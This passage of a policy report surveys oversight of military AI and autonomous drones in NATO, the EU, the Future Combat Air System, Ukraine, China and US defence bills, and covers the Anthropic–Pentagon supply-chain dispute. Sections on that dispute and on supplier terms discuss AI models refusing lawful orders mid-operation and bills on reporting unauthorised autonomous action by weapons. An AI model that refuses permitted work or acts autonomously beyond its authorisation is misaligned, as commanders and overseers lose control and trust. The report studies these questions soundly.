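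In 2022 the allies created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Its first big task was a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO hoped to finish by the end of 2023. According to JSP 936, the board was still developing it in November 2024. A common standard would matter most in coalition operations, when a British pilot may have to rely on targets found by another country's software. Until one is in use, JSP 936 requires British officers to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, which is difficult if the ally will not share its test data.

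In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System, the American targeting software made by Palantir, for its own use, only about six months after setting out what it needed. The announcement emphasised this speed and gave no error rates. That is a reason for caution, because Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

The European Union has even less control over military AI. Its AI Act exempts systems made solely for military use, so a combat drone needs none of the checks that the Act requires for products such as medical software. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on weapons, published a white paper to fill part of this gap. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* brings together work on standards, testing, human factors and ethics, and encourages a common approach. It is not binding,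 and national defence ministries still decide what evidence is enough.

### From principles to design in the Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System is a French, German and Spanish project to develop a crewed fighter that would fly with uncrewed aircraft. In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the responsible use of new technology in the system. The forum brought together engineers, officials, academics and people from churches and foundations.

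The forum's most useful contribution was a method for assessing specific uses of AI in the aircraft, such as recognising targets. Its engineers applied an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, written with civilian systems in mind, to these uses. The questions cover topics including human oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability. The forum also worked on a demonstrator in which a user assesses possible air-defence targets that software has found in images from uncrewed aircraft.

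A simplified example shows how a principle can become a design requirement:

1. The principle is that a person must be able to oversee the software.
2. The use is identifying a missile launcher in a drone's image.
3. The checklist question is whether the operator could notice a wrong identification.
4. The answer is no if the screen shows only the word "launcher".
5. The requirement is therefore that the screen also shows the original image, the features behind the label and the next most likely label.
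6. The test is to give operators some images of cranes labelled as launchers and count how many they reject.

The last two steps matter most because a company has to pay engineers to build the display and can fail the test, whereas endorsing human oversight costs it nothing. The work also comes early, when changing a screen layout is cheap.

The forum can only advise, though, and cannot reject a design or halt a payment. One of its founders is also a main contractor for the aircraft. To enforce the forum's advice, governments would have to write the requirements into contracts and have someone else run the tests.

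It is unclear which aircraft the requirements would apply to. Airbus and the French firm Dassault spent much of 2025 arguing over who would lead work on the crewed fighter. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Requirements for a target-recognition screen could still apply to another aircraft, but testers would have to repeat the trials with that aircraft's sensors and crews.

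### Ukraine: approval in weeks, evidence from the front

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence authorises drones for military supply, and during the war it simplified the process so that a new model can be approved in weeks. Units also buy drones directly or receive them from volunteers, so it is often a unit commander who decides whether to trust an AI guidance module, after watching it work.

Manufacturers make improvements just as quickly. Operators send them footage and complaints, and engineers send back revised software. Brave1, a government-backed technology cluster, connects developers with units and has invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Under a separate scheme, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can spend them on more equipment, so drones that work attract more orders.

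A March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of attack drones at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous guidance and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. Taking the midpoint of each range, autonomous guidance would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about seven to fewer than two. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units already hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, though new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. The official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI guidance.

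The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Reaching 75 per cent is a fivefold improvement from 15 per cent, but less than a twofold one from 40 per cent. None of these figures comes from a published trial that compared similar drones in similar conditions. Pilots may also use the guidance mainly when they can see the target clearly. A unit could measure the module's effect by switching it on for every second drone, whatever the weather, and recording all the results.

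Like other combat records, a hit rate does not show what the drones that missed their targets struck instead. The points scheme makes this worse because it gives units a reason to upload their hits but not their mistakes.

With most terminal guidance, a person still picks the target and the software only completes the attack, so the weapon would usually be semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Ukraine must also review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, but little is publicly known about how it reviews guidance software or when an update needs a new review. There is also little evidence about other AI it uses. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition based on what the company says are 2 billion images from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues note that the system's reliability remains unclear.

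Ukraine has a strong argument for accepting this, because jamming defeats many ordinary drones and soldiers die while they wait for better ones. The argument is strongest for a drone that follows a chosen tank across a battlefield that civilians have left. It would not justify accepting the same level of evidence for software that picks its own targets in an occupied town.

### China: a stated limit and few test results

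In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets;
- it can learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations.

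A natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, in which case almost none would. An uncrewed jet that chose its own targets would not count if a commander could call it back. China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and able to be suspended at any time. Testers could check that, but the paper doesn't specify how quickly the weapon must stop or what should happen when jamming blocks the order.

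China is developing such aircraft. It paraded several uncrewed combat jets in Beijing in September 2025, and two months later its air force released footage of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with crewed fighters. The footage doesn't show which decisions the drone makes.

China's air-combat AI is harder to assess. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that AI opponents had beaten experienced pilots in simulated dogfights. A 2023 paper by Chinese researchers described a real dogfight in which an AI-controlled drone beat a drone flown by a person on the ground. That resembles the early stages of the American work, but a small drone with a remote pilot is a much easier opponent than a crewed fighter. The public accounts are all of successes, and there are no figures for human takeovers, crashes or wrong targets across a whole test programme.

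China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has a department for weapons development, but China has not made clear who approves an autonomous mode or what evidence they need. This secrecy does not prove that testing is poor. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found defence experts worried about technical barriers to using military AI. Some people in the system evidently understand the difficulties, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have the power to delay a weapon.

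### Speed and documented assurance

| | Who approves | Evidence required | Human role | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The organisation, defence committees, a top official or ministers, depending on risk | A safety case, independent data and retesting, with no general pass marks | Meaningful control, at any stage of the weapon's life | Main rules and a yearly-statement summary, but not the risk toolkit or weapon test results |
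| NATO | Each member state | Left to members; common standard slow to arrive | Governability, including a way to switch off | Principles and strategy |
| Ukraine | Defence ministry, and in practice often the unit | Basic checks, then results in combat | Usually a person picks the target | Hit rates from officials, companies and researchers, with few error rates |
| China | Unclear | Unknown | Human control, in its stated policy | Diplomatic papers, displays and selected successes |

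Britain can show who is responsible for a weapon and what they should have checked, but documents alone are a poor measure of safety, and it has published no results that would show whether the checks work. Ukraine learns within days whether a drone hits tanks. A high hit rate is also a poor measure of safety by itself, because Ukraine may never learn how often the drone hits something else.

Much of Ukraine's speed comes from direct contact between users and engineers, which doesn't require giving up testing. A developer that updates a target recogniser every week could keep 3,000 recorded scenes of civilian vehicles out of training and run each new version on them overnight. If the recogniser marked no vehicle as a target, and the scenes were varied and typical of the front, this would rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,000. A separate team would have to hold the recordings and keep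 replacing them, because engineers who see the results every week will gradually tune the software to pass. The update could still reach the front the next morning, with a record of what it was tested on.

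## Oversight by legislatures, courts and suppliers

Legislatures, courts and suppliers are outside the chain of command of the armed force seeking a weapon. In 2026, all three became involved in a dispute in the United States over who may set limits on military AI.

### What outsiders can do

A legislature can demand reports. The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and changes to Directive 3000.09, as described earlier, and report yearly on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The reporting duties specific to autonomous weapons mostly cover officials' decisions, so a committee could learn that they had approved a drone without learning how often it picked the wrong target in trials.

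Lawmakers can also require tests by law, but they need to know enough about testing to draft a requirement that a weapon could fail to meet.

Withholding money takes less expertise. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted to cut nearly $137 million from CCA research, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A plain cut slows a programme without making it safer, and the programme might even save the money by testing less. Holding money back until the Pentagon produces something specific is usually better. The Senate's defence bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit some funds until the Pentagon reports on its route for buying software and revises how it uses that route. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the bill also restricts officials'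 travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could do the same with the CCA, releasing money for each new batch only after seeing how often the mission software labelled friendly aircraft as hostile.

Courts can act only when someone with a legal grievance sues, and the evidence they need, such as test records and combat footage, may stay classified. A supplier can refuse to sell its software or attach conditions to the sale. It knows how it trained the software but may not see how it is used on a classified network, while the Pentagon sees the use but may lack the training data.

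Secrecy affects these overseers unequally. Members of the defence committees can receive classified briefings, while reporters and most outside experts cannot.

### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the rules. The draft does not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

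Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or stop an attack;
- include fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic;
- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

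The second item is more demanding than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy before launch. The third is awkward for an uncrewed jet because nobody can take manual control if jamming has cut the link. A sensible version for aircraft would require the jet to stop attacking and fly home if it loses the link. Testers could check this by cutting the link during a simulated attack.

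Target records would help investigators most, but for learned software, the "logic" behind a choice may be millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The engagement record described earlier would be more useful because investigators could use it to rerun the same scene.

The draft would also put the senior review into law, so that only Congress could remove it. At present the Pentagon can weaken the review by rewriting its own directive, as it is now under orders to do. Lawmakers would specify criteria for testing, and the operational test office would have to ensure that systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office might not be able to carry out this duty unless Congress also pays for the staff.

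Finally, the draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an expert, Tsotniashvili, who calls the Senate text a step forward but wants more specific rules so that human oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial". That criticism seems right, because a jet could have a stop button but leave the operator only two seconds to use it. The law could require operator trials like those described earlier.

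### How the other bills differ

The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an autonomous weapon that can select and attack targets "without human supervision" from entering service unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that it was reliable and allowed for ultimate human responsibility. A separate team would first have to try to jam, spoof and deceive the weapon. Testers would repeat the tests after any significant software update or change in its operating environment.

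This would be a big change, because the director's verdict on a weapon is currently only advice. But the veto would not cover a supervised weapon, even one that chose all its own targets. A programme could avoid certification by giving an operator a cancel button, even if the operator had no time to press it. Several of the bill's design rules also apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that designed a drone with no radio link might argue that a stop button was inappropriate. Legislators should check whether any final text keeps this phrase.

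Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), goes further and also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. Many of its rules would therefore apply to the CCA as the Air Force describes it. An uncrewed aircraft that lost contact could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would defeat the main military purpose of an autonomous mode, which is to keep fighting through jamming. A variant would need new approval if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differed materially from those of the approved weapon. Expected countermeasures are a useful addition to the directive's list.

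Schiff's bill has some weak points:

- The commander accountable for each attack would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon. That could be a general who has never seen its test results, which would fail the tracing condition described earlier.
- Tests "may", but need not, examine whether operators have time to reject a recommendation.
- An exemption for urgent defence lists "unmanned aircraft systems" without making clear whether it means defences against drones or the drones themselves. It applies only where death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable, but a bill about drones should not leave this open.
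- The Pentagon would have to stop using any existing system that it could not declare compliant, yet it would also have to submit any justification for continuing to use it.

Don Beyer's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), is intended to reduce automation bias. For five years, it would require commanders or operators to verify each target with a source not produced purely by AI. This would help only if the second source were independent, because a person looking at the same blurred image would often repeat the software's mistake.

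Senator Elissa Slotkin has also introduced a bill. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text is less specific about preventing domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

### The incident repository

The committee's draft would create what the committee calls a "centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, 2026) for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill shows how one could work. Units would report any case in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if no attack followed, as when a pilot refused to fire. The Pentagon would model the repository on aviation safety reporting, share lessons across the department and give the defence committees a classified briefing at least twice a year. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal.

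A repository like this can reveal patterns, such as several units seeing the same fault at sunset. Estimating an error rate would also require the total number of encounters. Twelve wrong labels would mean an error rate of 0.4 per cent in 3,000 encounters but 4 per cent in 300. Kelly's list of reportable events doesn't include encounters in which nothing went wrong, so the Pentagon would have to collect the total separately. It should also expect reports to rise at first. A commander who punished units for reporting more would soon receive fewer reports and learn less.

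Schiff's bill would have the operational test office run the repository. This would make it harder for a programme to hide its failures, though the bill does not list near misses.

### Where the final bill stands

Congress does not appear to have passed a final defence bill by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, by 50 votes to 46, because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

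According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), lawmakers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text after the November elections. Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily that he expected them to settle the bill alongside defence spending, which must pass by 11 December to avoid a shutdown. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bills will lapse and the Democrats, who will control both chambers, can start again.

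Incident reporting is the proposal most likely to survive the negotiations, because the House version also includes a programme to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. None of these proposals binds officials until a bill passes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In a court petition reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy and insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass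 surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic estimates the lost business at billions of dollars.

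The Pentagon based the label on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the label that the Pentagon had applied under a law about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that the law did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

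On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label. The law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives were irrelevant. The majority also accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth welcomed the ruling as confirmation of the label. Anthropic replied that another court had already found the parallel label unlawful.

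Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public yet, so the September ruling stands.

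Neither court had to decide whether Claude could select targets reliably, but the September ruling affects anyone who builds safety limits into military software. If a supplier decided on its own to train a drone not to fire near airliners, the majority's reading might make that limit a supply-chain risk, even though it would be a feature if the Pentagon had asked for it. Suppliers now have a strong reason to get every such limit into the written specification, which would also let testers check it.

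### Terms for other suppliers

In the part of its Pentagon contract that it published at the end of February 2026, OpenAI permits its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, this clause may add little to the Pentagon's own restrictions. Anthropic's ban did not depend on Pentagon policy. OpenAI also limited its models to cloud servers, which keeps them off the drones themselves. But a model on a server could still choose targets and send them to drones, so an evaluator would need to trace where the choice is made.

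NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, bars suppliers from disabling AI systems without federal approval. It addresses the danger that a supplier could switch off something troops depend on. This concern predates the Anthropic dispute. Tech Policy Press describes fears that companies selling missile defence by subscription could shut it off or restrict it for arbitrary reasons.

The ban is reasonable for a weapon in use, since a jet whose software stops in mid-flight endangers the people who rely on it. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If its engineers find outside working hours that an update makes drones mistake ambulances for lorries, they need an official who can approve a shutdown within minutes. Contracts should name that official, and exercises should test whether suppliers can reach them at any hour.

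Congress is considering two other ways to manage suppliers. A Senate bill, S. 4656, would require AI suppliers to notify the Pentagon of certain incidents, including unauthorised autonomous action and previously undisclosed dangerous capabilities. The Senate's defence bill would require competition for AI contracts, attention to the government's right to audit, and protection against dependence on one supplier. If the Pentagon could change models easily, it would have less reason to treat one company's refusal as a threat, though it would still have to retest each weapon with the new model.

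### Should a company limit military use?

The democratic case against company limits is that voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not a company's directors. Slotkin, who wants more restraint on military AI, told a Senate hearing that a private company should not "get to decide what the rules are", Military Times reported. She thought Congress should set them. The practical objection is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will not refuse a lawful order halfway through.

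Companies have a case for limiting how their models are used because they have seen them fail in ways that a buyer may not discover for months. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. If developers share responsibility for the result, it is hard to justify making them supply a product for a use they consider unsafe. The government was also demanding freedom to use a kind of software that its manual on operational testing of AI does not yet cover.

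That argument supports a limit based on reliability, and the limit should change as the evidence does. Building a model gives a company no special authority on whether autonomous killing is wrong in principle. A company may still decline to take part for moral reasons, as a person may, and the government may then buy from someone else. Blacklisting goes further, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in Pentagon work.

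Much of the conflict would disappear if the military and the supplier agreed on limits before signing a contract and tested whether the model followed them. Testers could give the model several hundred lawful orders and count how many it refuses, then give it forbidden orders and count how many it obeys. The supplier would have to disclose known failures but could not disable a fielded system on its own. Congress would decide which uses no contract may permit. This would not satisfy a company that objects to a use Congress allows, and that company should be free to withdraw before anyone depends on its product.

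### Questions to ask about a drone programme

An overseer can ask the questions below about any American programme. If the answer is classified, the overseer can still usefully ask whether the relevant document exists, when someone last updated it and who signed it. The Pentagon may use other names for some of these documents.

| Question | Document that should answer it |
|---|---|
| Can any mode select targets without an operator, and who allowed that? | The senior approvals, the record of an exemption, or the waiver and its notice to Congress |
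| Where, and against what, is the weapon lawful? | The legal review, with its conditions on use |
| How many wrong attacks are acceptable, and who chose the number? | The requirements document and the approved test plan |
| How often did the software mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets? | The operational test report, with the number of encounters and the software version |
| How many planted errors did operators catch, and how quickly could they stop an attack? | The report on operator trials |
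| What has changed since those tests? | The version history and the results of regression tests |
| What has gone wrong in service, including near misses? | The incident log |
| Who can suspend the weapon, and after how many errors? | The fielding approval and the monitoring plan |
| What can the supplier restrict or switch off, and what must it disclose? | The contract, including its terms on use, data and audits |
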